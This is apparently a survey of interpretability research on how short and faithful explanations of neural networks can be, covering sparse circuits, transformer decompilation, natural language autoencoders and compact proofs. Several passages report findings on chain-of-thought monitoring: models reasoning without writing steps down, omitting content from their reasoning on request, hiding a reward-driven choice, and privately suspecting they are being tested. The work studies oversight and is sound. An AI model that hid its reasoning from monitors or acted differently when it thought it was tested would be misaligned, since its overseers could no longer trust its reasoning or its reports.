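Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues used this to predict a failure they had not seen before, in which a long list dilutes the signal and causes a mistake. They confirmed the prediction on the complete, unpruned model, and long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability.

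Even at this size, Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand. The models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model larger improves both, but they had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce frontier models. They also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two. When they changed the quotation-type signal in the sparse model and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other quotation mark.

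A later replication, *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, also found smaller circuits in sparse models, but it presents evidence that pruning can "find" circuits that were not in the original model. Earlier studies had shown that similar switches can make even a network with random weights perform well on vision tasks. In that case, the search for switches creates the ability, so a pruned circuit's good performance doesn't prove that the full model works the same way. Gao and colleagues found that performance fell severely when they disabled only the circuit's nodes, which is some evidence against this worry. But this result shows only that the nodes matter, and they accept that full confidence would need stricter tests.

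Gao and colleagues' circuits each cover one narrow task. A 2026 follow-up, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, uses language models to test whether people can understand individual weights across all the training data. That is closer to the global explanation an inspector would need to rule out a behaviour.

### Turning a transformer into a program

A network circuit usually applies to inputs of one length or format, whereas a program can cover every length. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extract programs from small trained transformers. Their language, D-RASP, is related to the B-RASP language used in the proofs about succinct transformers, but it uses softmax attention, as practical transformers do.

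The method begins by translating the network exactly into a program, which requires replacing layer normalisation with a simpler linear operation. The program starts with two variables, one for the token at each position and one for the position itself. Each attention head creates a new version of every existing variable, and each MLP adds one more variable. A layer with H heads therefore turns v variables into v(H + 1) + 1. With four heads per layer, the two initial variables become 11 after one layer, 56 after two and 1,406 after four. With 12 layers of 12 heads, the total would be about 49 trillion, so an exact translation can be far too long to read even when the language is readable.

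Huang and colleagues then remove every part that has little effect on the output, expanding and pruning the program in stages so they never have to write it out in full. Where possible, they also replace learned tables of numbers with simple operations such as "the two tokens are equal". They count the result as faithful if it matches the transformer's predictions on at least 90% of inputs. An input counts as a match only if the predictions agree at every position that mattered in training.

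The method often recovered short programs from transformers that could handle inputs longer than those they were trained on. One program finds the most common symbol by counting how often each appears. Another copies a string by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and outputting whatever followed it. A third checks nested brackets by counting them. Decompilation did not succeed on transformers that failed on longer inputs. Huang and colleagues suggest that these models rely on more entangled mechanisms, but a failed search doesn't prove that no short program exists.

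These results partly answer the question that the succinctness theorems left open. Some trained transformers have short programs, at least among small models trained on formal tasks. Under the 90% threshold, however, a program can count as faithful and still be wrong on one input in ten.

### How the choice of parts changes the length

The size of a network circuit depends on what counts as a part. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, has a total of 234 attention heads and MLP blocks, but 239,616 MLP neurons. A sparse autoencoder offers another way to divide the model, by describing the activity at each layer as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), between 10,700 and 31,100 of these features respond differently to a prompt and an altered version of it, before any pruning. A circuit of 20 attention heads may look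 shorter than one of 200 neurons, but each head contains many more parameters than a neuron and may do many unrelated jobs.

Small changes in the choice of parts can have a large effect. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, makes verbs agree with their subjects. Given "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". The researchers set everything outside a circuit to its average value and measured how much of this preference remained. If m is the strength of the preference, the circuit's faithfulness is

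(m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with the full model − m with nothing)

so a score of 1 means that the circuit preserves the whole preference.

An MLP computes the activity of its neurons, then mixes the results to form its output. Circuits made of individual neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of individual output values, although both describe the same MLPs. Arora and colleagues think this is because the network applies a nonlinear operation to each neuron separately, which encourages single neurons to carry meaning, and the mixing step then spreads that meaning over many outputs.

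The size of a neuron circuit also depended on how researchers chose the neurons. Neuron circuits chosen with a standard method were somewhat larger than circuits made of autoencoder features. The difference disappeared when researchers used a better estimate of each neuron's effect, which gave nearly perfect faithfulness with about 200 neurons. Part of the apparent advantage of features therefore came from how researchers had measured neurons.

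By contrast, Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features clearly outperformed neurons. They used varied prompts and measured how easy each part was to interpret, whereas Arora and colleagues measured a single choice between two verb forms. A set of 200 neurons could control that choice even if a person found many of them hard to understand.

### Charging for the dictionary

A list of active features is useful only to a reader who can look up what each feature does. The minimum-description-length principle includes this cost by comparing descriptions on their total length:

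length of the dictionary + length of the list of active features for each input + length of the corrections for errors

Without the first term, a researcher could give every possible prompt its own feature. Each response would then have a one-item explanation, but the dictionary would be as long as a table of all the model's answers. Ameisen and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". No single feature was active on all 12, and features became more specific as the dictionary grew.

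A dictionary can be much larger than the network it describes. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder with two million features for Gemma 2 2B, on a billion tokens, would take 3.8 × 10^20 arithmetic operations. Training usually takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the transcoder would have about 63 billion parameters, more than 20 times as many as Gemma 2 2B.

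The dictionary can still shorten a record of what the network does, because the dictionary stays the same length however many inputs the record covers. At 8 bits per number, it takes about 500 billion bits. Listing the activity of all 239,616 neurons at one token takes about 1.9 million bits. If 100 features are active, listing them instead takes about 2,900 bits, with 21 bits to identify each feature and 8 for its strength. If we ignore errors, the total saving would match the length of the dictionary after about 265,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long novel. But anyone who has the network can recompute its activity without a record, so the saving matters mainly to someone who wants to read what happened on particular inputs.

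Researchers can also split up the network's weights instead of its activity. Gao and colleagues mention methods that write the weights as a sum of simple components and try to make only a few components matter for each input. For example, a weight matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns contains a million numbers. The simplest kind of component, a rank-one matrix, is the product of one column and one row, so it takes 2,000 numbers to write down. If no row of the original matrix is a combination of the others, the sum needs at least 1,000 components, or two million numbers, which is twice the length of the original matrix. But if only ten components matter for a particular input, 20,000 numbers are enough to describe how the matrix handles it.

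The length of a sparse model is also easy to underestimate, because a full description must record which weights are nonzero. When one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, recording the position of each takes about 11 bits, in addition to the bits for its value. Gao and colleagues found that enlarging a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made its circuits smaller. But each position takes more bits to record in a larger model, so the full description gets longer even though the explanation of each task gets shorter.

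### Can a full explanation be much shorter than the network?

Sparsify, a research agenda in interpretability, aims to describe networks by breaking them into parts that are rarely active at the same time. Some researchers argue that a full explanation can't be much shorter than the network itself. On that view, a manual for a 10-terabyte model would also take about 10 terabytes, roughly as much text as 10 million copies of *Moby-Dick*. If the manual could rely on concepts that people already know, it might be 100 times shorter, which is still 100,000 copies.

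The sceptics' estimate depends on how far a trained network can be compressed. Huang and colleagues reduced some trained networks to programs a few lines long, but a large language model is harder to compress because it has also memorised many unrelated facts. An explanation that predicts its answers exactly must contain those facts or rely on a reader who already knows them.

Supporters of the agenda reply that nobody has to read the whole manual. AI systems could do most of the work, or write only the parts needed to answer a particular question. The required accuracy also depends on the use. Auditing a model for deception might only require explaining the 0.0001% of the network involved in deceiving people. In a 10-terabyte model, that is 10 megabytes, or about as much text as ten novels. The sceptics accept that this approach is plausible but point out that a sparse description can still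 be very large.

An auditor who reads only those 10 megabytes also has to know that the remaining 99.9999% of the network can't produce deception in some other way. A short explanation of the known mechanism doesn't establish this.

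## Why are explanations in plain English so short, and what do they leave out?

English explanations are short partly because readers already know what the words mean, and partly because the words leave many cases undecided. Relying on what readers know doesn't make an explanation less accurate, as long as writer and reader understand the words the same way. But an explanation that leaves cases undecided is shorter because it describes less of the model's behaviour.

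### What the reader already knows

Suppose a researcher describes one of a language model's features by writing "this feature responds to legal language". Picking a word from a list of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits, so the six words take about 94 bits. A reader who had never come across legal language would need a longer explanation, such as a list of legal terms. Choosing 1,000 terms from the same 50,000 words takes about 7,100 bits, and the list would still leave out how lawyers put those terms together.

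Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, account for the reader's knowledge by defining length as |E|_B, the number of bits that an explanation E needs given a background theory B. The same explanation can therefore have different lengths for different people. A lawyer needs one word for "estoppel", while most other people need a paragraph. Unlike a dictionary of features, the definitions that an English sentence relies on are in the reader's memory, so nobody counts their length.

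Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast this measure with parsimony, which counts the entities an explanation mentions. They warn that parsimony can count a very complex entity the same as a very simple one. For example, "responds to legal language" and "responds to commas" each mention one kind of text, but a programmer can write an exact test for commas in one line.

### Three meanings of "legal language"

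The researcher's sentence could mean at least three precise rules. The feature might respond to any text that contains a term from a fixed list, such as "defendant", "damages" or "habeas corpus". It might instead respond to any text from a legal document, or to any text about crime or the courts. The table shows how these rules apply to four texts.

| Text | Contains a listed term | Comes from a legal document | Is about crime or the courts |
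|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep the garden tidy", in a lease | No | Yes | No |
| "Their new album is called *Habeas Corpus*", in a music review | Yes | No | No |
| "Police caught him stealing a car", in a newspaper | No | No | Yes |
| "The court orders the defendant to pay damages", in a judgment | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The rules give different answers for the lease, the music review and the newspaper, so a reader can't tell from the sentence how the feature will respond to them. This is easy to miss in a test. If 980 of 1,000 test texts are clear cases, such as court judgments and cake recipes, any two of the rules give the same answer for at least 98% of the texts.

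The missing information can also be measured in bits. Suppose someone describes the lender's model as "it refuses risky applicants", and all readers agree on what this implies for all but 1,000 of the 1,048,576 possible applications. Then 2^1,000 policies fit the description, and identifying the right one can take another 1,000 bits, or fewer if the undecided cases follow a simple pattern.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a test that penalises this kind of vagueness. They call an explanation "hard to vary" if no small edit increases

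log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data, and k(E) is the explanation's complexity. If a reader of "legal language" has to toss a coin for each of 20 borderline texts, the explanation loses 20 bits compared with a rule that predicts them all correctly. Replacing the vague phrase with that rule improves the score if the rule adds fewer than 20 bits of complexity.

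A vague explanation is also hard to refute. If the feature responds to the newspaper report of the car theft, the explanation's author can say that theft is a legal matter. If it doesn't, the author can say that newspapers don't use legal language. Someone who had proposed the fixed list of terms would have to admit a mistake if the feature responded.

### Testing an explanation by prediction

Researchers usually test an English explanation by having a person or a second model use only the text to predict what a component or the whole model will do. They then compare the predictions with the actual behavior.

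In 2023, researchers at OpenAI used this method on GPT-2 XL, an older language model. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation for each of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, then used the explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each token in a passage. The researchers based each explanation's score on the correlation between the predicted and real activity. Most explanations scored poorly, and just over 1,000 scored at least 0.8.

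Later that year, Jing Huang and colleagues applied a stricter standard in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They read each explanation as a claim that the neuron responds to all texts about a concept and to no others. Even the explanations given with the most confidence had high error rates. Huang and colleagues also changed the neurons' activity to test whether this altered how the model used the concept, and found little or no effect.

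A prediction score depends on the reader as well as the explanation. If the feature follows the fixed list of terms, a reader who takes "legal language" to mean legal vocabulary will predict it well, but one who thinks of crime reports will not. So a high score from GPT-4 doesn't guarantee that a human inspector would make the same predictions.

### Turning a model's activity into text

Newer methods use a language model to put an activation directly into words. An activation is the list of numbers that represents a model's internal state at one position in a text. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) contrasts these methods with ones that first split the activation into features.

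*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses an existing procedure to answer a question about the target model, then trains a second model to give the same answer in words. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) uses one shared model to explain several others, with a small adapter that converts each model's activations into a form the shared model can read. On classifying texts, retrieving facts and summarising, the shared model was competitive with strong methods in which each model explains only itself.

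Training of this kind needs examples for which researchers already know the right answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this requirement by testing whether the text contains enough information to rebuild the activation. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a description. A second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and it also improves the reconstructor. The score is

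1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

so a reconstructor that always guesses the mean scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The trained systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

*Exploring generalization in NLAs*, a replication, points out that this test should discourage vagueness. If a description fits thousands of different activations, the reconstructor can do little better than output their average.

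The descriptions are short compared with the activations, but not with the text the model is reading. An activation in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, has 3,584 numbers, or about 57,000 bits at 16 bits each, while a description of 150 tokens takes about 2,600 bits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' system writes about 500 tokens for every activation. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would therefore take about five million tokens, and they consider it impractical to do this for much longer transcripts.

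#### Evidence that the descriptions are informative

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions by editing them. Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house", along with other related words. They then used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. When the change was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" replaced "rabbit" as the most common endings, although this worked only about half the time.

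The descriptions also helped explain why an early version of the same model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. They referred to a Russian-speaking user long before the model wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated replies.

Another use is to look for suspicions that a model doesn't express. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random positions from each transcript and counted the transcript as "aware" if any of the descriptions suggested that the model thought it was being tested. In ten of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts met this standard, and in seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. For comparison, two of 50 ordinary coding sessions met the standard, and both were about designing evaluations. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail,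 the measure found fewer suspicions than the model had openly expressed, apparently because the 50 positions often missed the relevant passage.

#### Fluent descriptions that are false

Many individual statements in these descriptions are false. When describing a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the system named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% about other details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, even as reconstruction improved.

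The researchers could measure these errors because they had the text that the model was reading. There is no such record for checking claims about what the model suspects or intends. The researchers advise reading the descriptions for themes and trusting a claim more if it recurs at several nearby positions. When they deleted one claim at a time, deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to identify which individual claims were false.

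*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests whether good reconstruction requires true descriptions. Before the main training, both copies of the model learn from descriptions in which Claude guesses what a model might be thinking about each text. The experimenters trained one system on Qwen2.5-7B this way. For another, they told Claude to make every statement in the descriptions false.

| Starting descriptions | Score before main training | Score after | Plausible claims before | Plausible claims after |
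|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second system rebuilt the activations almost as well as the first, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. This may be because even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. A system that started with only the paragraph about the last word reached 0.67. The false statements may also have varied with the text in a regular way, so that the reconstructor learned to recover the activation from words that would mislead a person.

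The experiment used one small model and limited training data, and larger systems may behave differently. The Opus 4.6 system had a lower reconstruction score, 0.61, but made far more plausible claims. The score measures how much information the reconstructor can extract from a description, but it is weak evidence of whether the description is true.

Training removed text that carried no information. When Claude ended every starting description with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. The descriptions had a length limit, so the system did better when it used that space for words that changed with the activation.

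### A model's own written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text explains in English how the model reached one answer, but the model can also use information that it never writes down. In one test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though this result changed with small details of the prompt.

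Researchers can test written reasoning by using it to make predictions, as they do with explanations of neurons. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) defines monitorability as how accurately a monitor can predict a specified property of a model's actions, such as what influenced an answer or which steps the model took to reach it. Reasoning can be useful for one of these predictions and useless for the other. For example, it might list every step of a calculation without revealing that the model had seen a hint.

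The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

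OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, to a greater ability to solve problems without written reasoning. Some changes in model design also increased this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over what its reasoning reveals. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect indicators of monitorability, but expects reasoning to become harder to monitor as models improve. A short chain of thought may therefore mean the problem was easy for the model, or the model did most of its reasoning without writing it down.

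### Putting a formal certificate into English and back

A computer can check an English explanation more strictly when the original is a formal object with a definite list of facts. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) does this for certificates, records that let a program confirm that a system has or lacks some property. The certificates concern financial procedures with 207 named states, such as "SanctionsScreening" and "CollateralCheck". A certificate might list the states on a path to a forbidden outcome.

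One neural network turns the certificate C into English, copying the names of states directly from it. A second network reads only the English and produces a new certificate, C′. A conventional program then compares the facts in the two certificates:

soundness = facts in both C and C′ / facts in C′

coverage = facts in both C and C′ / facts in C

For example, if C lists five states and C′ contains four of them and nothing else, soundness is 1 and coverage is 4/5. If C′ also contains one invented state, soundness and coverage are both 4/5. Rodriguez and colleagues count an explanation as sound only if C′ contains no wrong facts.

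With the best single setting for generating text, 61.7% of explanations for 420 test certificates were sound. This rose to 90.0% when the system chose settings by type of certificate. For types that were hard to put into words, it tried 37 settings and kept the explanation with the highest coverage. The figure was 82.4% on phrasings that the networks had not seen in training.

Rodriguez and colleagues also tested 16 pairings of general-purpose language models, in which one model wrote the explanation and another rebuilt the certificate. The best pairing reached 76.1%, but each pairing had only one attempt per certificate. The trained networks beat this only when they could use the checker to choose between settings.

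How well an explanation works also depends on its reader. Each of the four language models did best when paired with another copy of itself. These pairs averaged 73.7%, and mixed pairs averaged 69.7%. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that each model has its own conventions for writing explanations, which other models don't always follow. The difference is small, but a human reader is probably less similar to the writer than another language model is.

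#### Errors that the round trip can miss

Of the 42 explanations that failed, 20 gave a state the wrong role, such as placing it in the wrong stage of a proof. Another 14 left out states, and eight misdescribed the certificate's structure. In 33 of the 42, the rebuilt certificate contained only one wrong fact.

Some failures come from the second network, which rebuilt only 96.4% of the certificates without a wrong fact when it read reference explanations written from experts' templates. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore treat 90.0% as a lower bound on the share of faithful explanations. But an ambiguous explanation can also pass if the network guesses the intended meaning, although a person might misread it. The true share could therefore be lower than 90.0%. Rodriguez and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they say they can't rule out that the networks have adapted to each other.

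Rodriguez and colleagues also looked for a private code between the two networks by altering the English before the second network read it. Shuffling the words reduced soundness from 61.7% to 6.2%, swapping two state names reduced it to 17.1%, and replacing all the content with random words reduced it to zero. These results show that the second network relies on the words and their order, but not that it understands them as a person would. For example, if both networks used "repeats" for steps that happen only once, the explanation would pass the round trip, and shuffling the words would still make it fail. Training on the experts' templates makes such a code less likely. The people responsible for the procedures said they could understand the explanations, but the researchers haven't yet run a formal study with human readers.

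| Error in the English explanation | Does the round trip catch it? |
|---|---|
| It names a state that isn't in the certificate | Yes, if the second network reads it correctly |
| It puts the steps in the wrong order | Yes, if the order is part of the recorded facts |
| It leaves out a state | Yes, as lower coverage, unless the second network fills the gap |
| It uses a word in a sense that only the two networks share | No |
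| It adds a conclusion that has no place in the certificate | No |
| It accurately explains a certificate for the wrong property | No |

Suppose the lender has a certificate that postcode never affects a decision, and the English version ends with "so the model treats all neighbourhoods alike". That conclusion doesn't follow, because the other inputs can still reveal the postcode. But the certificate has no field for claims about neighbourhoods, so the second network could still rebuild it perfectly from the English version, and the comparison would find no error.

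## Can understanding a network shorten a proof about it?

Understanding how a network works can shorten a proof about it, at least for some very small networks. A computer can prove how accurate a network is by running it on every possible input. A researcher who understands the network can write a proof that skips most of those runs. The shorter proof usually guarantees less, because it has to assume the worst possible behaviour from every part the researcher doesn't understand. For complete language models, even small ones, these assumptions have so far made the guarantee too weak to be useful.

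### A network that finds the largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random starting point, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer has one layer with a single attention head, no MLP, and 8,320 weights. On average, they gave the correct output for 99.92% of the 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs.

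The attention head gives each number a score that rises with its size, and softmax turns the scores into weights. An increase of 1 in a number raises its score by about 1.236, which multiplies its weight by e^1.236, or about 3.4. The head then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. For example, if the input is 5, 40, 12, 38, then 40 gets about 92% of the weight and 38 gets nearly all the rest, so the network outputs 40.

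Copying is less reliable for numbers up to about 6, but only 7^4 = 2,401 inputs consist entirely of such numbers. The order of the numbers and the direct connection that bypasses the attention head have almost no effect on the answer.

### Assuming the worst about unexplained parts

The explanation that the network attends to larger numbers and copies them doesn't prove that the network is accurate. The actual attention scores rise unevenly as the numbers get larger, and the parts of the network that the explanation ignores have small effects that might sometimes change the answer.

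Each of Gross and colleagues' proofs has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any network of this design. The second is the trace of that calculation on one network's weights, ending in a guaranteed minimum accuracy for that network. A person needs to check the argument only once for all 151 networks, and a computer does the calculations. The argument is short, so the researchers measure a proof's length by the length of its trace.

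Researchers used ablation to test some of the network circuits described earlier, replacing everything outside each circuit with its average value. A proof needs a stricter test, so Gross and colleagues used a "pessimal ablation", which sets the unexplained parts to whatever values would do the most harm. If the network still gives the right answer with those values, it must also do so with the real ones.

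Suppose that for a group of inputs, the explained parts give the right answer a lead of at least 5 points over every other answer. If the unexplained parts can reduce this lead by at most 3, the network is right on the whole group, and the computer doesn't have to run it on any of those inputs. If they could reduce it by 6, the proof would have to count every input in the group as a mistake, even if the network gets them all right.

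### Shorter proofs with weaker guarantees

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies. The table compares four of them, with accuracies averaged over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 (141 trillion) | 0.9992 | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 (34 million) | 0.953 | 2^14 |
| Subcubic | 2^21 (2.1 million) | 0.702 | 2^13 |
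| Subcubic, without the "mean+diff" trick | 2^21 (2.1 million) | 0.349 | 2^13 |

All four rows describe the same networks, so the lower accuracies are weaknesses of the proofs.

The brute-force proof runs the network on every input. The cubic proof considers only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. Because attention takes a weighted average, Gross and colleagues can prove that if the network is right on certain simpler inputs, it is also right on the original input. For 12, 40, 5, 38, the simpler inputs include 12, 40, 12, 38 and 5, 40, 5, 38. The computer therefore checks combinations of three numbers instead of four. It also calculates the attention scores and other reusable results once, in advance. The cubic proof's trace is about four million times shorter than the brute-force trace, and its guaranteed accuracy is less than five percentage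 points lower.

The subcubic proof checks numbers only in pairs. It relies on the finding that attention rises steadily with a number's size and hardly depends on the last number in the input. When the other numbers are well below the largest, the proof can therefore treat them as a group and assume the worst case. This makes the trace another 16 times shorter but lowers the guarantee to 70.2%.

#### The mean+diff trick

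Without one piece of algebra, the subcubic proof would guarantee only 34.9%. The difficulty is to find the smallest possible value of a sum f(x, y) + g(y, z) without trying every combination of x, y and z. An obvious method is to find the smallest value of each part separately and add them:

smallest f(x, y) + smallest g(y, z)

This is always a valid lower bound, but the two smallest values may come from different values of y, which can't occur together.

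Suppose the right answer's lead is f + g, and y, the largest number in the input, is either 20 or 50. When y is 20, f is 0 and g is between 9 and 11. When y is 50, f is 10 and g is between −1 and 1. The lead is at least 9 in both cases, so the network is always right. But the obvious method adds the smallest f, 0, to the smallest g, −1. This gives a lower bound of −1, so the method can't rule out a mistake.

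The trick is to split g into its average over z, which depends only on y, and the difference from that average:

smallest [f(x, y) + average of g over z] + smallest [g(y, z) − average of g over z]

In the example, the averages are 10 and 0, so the first bracket is 10 for both values of y. The smallest difference is −1, so the bound is 9, which is exact. The calculation still handles only two variables at a time. It works well when g depends strongly on y and only slightly on z, and the researchers knew from studying the network which parts behave like this.

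#### Measuring what remains unexplained

Gross and colleagues measure understanding by counting "unexplained dimensions", the values someone would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour completely if the network has the structure the proof assumes. Brute force assumes no structure, so it leaves 64 output scores for each of the 16,777,216 inputs, or 2^30 values. The cubic proof treats the network as a few tables, the three largest of which have 64 × 64 entries each. Together they have about 12,800 entries, or 2^14 to the nearest power of two.

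Proofs that left fewer dimensions unexplained tended to be shorter. The researchers couldn't shorten the part of the proof about copying, apparently because they didn't know how the network's matrices combine to copy a number. Networks whose attention scores fitted the simple pattern more closely tended to get a higher guarantee from a proof of the same length.

Even the subcubic proof takes 2.1 million operations, far more than the network's 8,320 weights. But Gross and colleagues are trying to shorten the trace of running the network on all its data, not the list of weights. This distinction also changes the debate about whether a manual for a 10-terabyte model would take 10 terabytes. If such a model has five trillion weights, it performs about ten trillion operations per token, so its trace over ten trillion tokens has about 10^26 operations. A 10-terabyte manual that could replace this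 trace would be much shorter than the trace, though still far too long for a person to read.

### How small errors add up to an empty guarantee

A proof can become useless even if every approximation in it is accurate. Suppose 100 parts of a network each have an error of up to 0.01 in either direction. If the errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and their total is usually around 0.1 or less. But unless the proof's author can show why they cancel, the proof has to cover the case where all 100 errors have the same sign and add up to 1. If the right answer leads by 0.5, the network is almost always right, but the proof can't guarantee it.

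Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with the attention scores. The table of scores is a product of several matrices, and one simple pattern in it is about 620 times as strong as the next, so keeping only that pattern causes little error. Simplifying each matrix before multiplying them would make the proof shorter. But the proof would then have to assume the worst case for how the leftover errors combine, and the resulting error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the accuracy guarantee trivial.

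The researchers could avoid this by multiplying the matrices in full, but that would make the proof longer again. They suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why errors in a network don't build up. If so, a network could be reliable without there being a short proof of its reliability.

### Two other small networks

In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues applied the method to a network with an MLP. The network adds two numbers from 0 to 58 and outputs the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent numbers as angles, but they had checked what the MLP does only by running it on every pair of numbers.

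Yip and colleagues found that the MLP approximates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, with one neuron for each rectangle. For inputs a and b and a possible answer c, the area is

(2/3) × cos(k(a + b − c))

where k is one of a few frequencies that the network uses. This value is largest when c is the right answer. The error in the approximation depends on how steep the curve is and how the rectangles are spaced, so a computer can bound the error for all 3,481 pairs of numbers by going through the 512 neurons once.

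The explanation guarantees only a loose bound on the relative error, 48% to 70% depending on the frequency, while the true error was 3% to 5%. The guarantee covers the MLP's calculation, not how often the whole network is right. The explanation requires every neuron to have the same main frequency in its input and output, which was true in 100 of 151 networks trained in the same way.

#### Choosing between explanations

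In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used proofs to compare rival explanations of networks that had learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Five objects have 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 pairs. Two earlier groups of researchers had given different explanations of such networks, and the paper proposed a third that unifies them.

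Their program first builds an idealised network that follows the new explanation exactly. This network treats all pairs symmetrically, so a single run shows whether it is right on all of them. For each pair, the program calculates how far the real network's output scores could differ from the idealised ones. If this difference is smaller than the right answer's lead in the idealised network, the real network must also be right. The program does not need to assume that the explanation is true, because a false explanation produces an idealised network that is far from the real one, which weakens the guarantee.

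The researchers tested 100 networks, all of which were 100% accurate. The program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them and nothing for about half. It took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. A similar program based on one of the earlier explanations guaranteed 0% for every network.

Many of the networks without a guarantee departed from the new explanation in one of two specific ways. Among the 55 networks with neither departure, the average guarantee was 91.7%. A failed proof is still only weak evidence against an explanation, because the proof's author may have made unnecessarily cautious assumptions. The earlier explanation that yielded no guarantee, for example, does describe real patterns in the weights.

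Supporters of the same earlier explanation had tested it by altering parts of the network, and their results were consistent with it. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated these experiments on a network that could not work as the explanation describes, and the results were still consistent with the explanation. A high guarantee is therefore much stronger evidence for an explanation than passing such tests.

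### The attempt on language models

For each of these proofs, people had to study the network and write an argument specific to it. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a general way to produce a proof from a crosscoder, a dictionary of features that reconstructs a network's activity at many layers at once. Researchers can train a crosscoder on any model, so they would no longer need a new argument for each one.

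The proof goes through the layers in order and limits how far the reconstructed activity can be from the real activity:

error after this layer ≤ K × error before this layer + new error

K is the largest factor by which a layer can enlarge a difference between two inputs. If K is 3 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the bound on the total error after ten layers is about 295, even if the real error is tiny.

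The paper tests the method on a 33-million-parameter model that writes short stories. The bounds for single MLP layers give some information, but the bound for the whole model is vacuous. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who consider this kind of proof a "gold standard" for evaluating explanations, say that scaling it to much larger models is an open problem.

Some of the new error arises when several features affect the same neuron, because the proof keeps only the feature with the largest effect and counts the others as error. In an ordinary crosscoder, the largest feature accounts for 30% of the total effect on an average neuron. Adding a penalty during training raised this to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction quality.

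The paper also tested one layer with each neuron receiving only its largest feature. With a moderate penalty, this preserved 63% of the crosscoder's performance with all its features, compared with 10% without a penalty. Developers can therefore make a dictionary easier to use in proofs.

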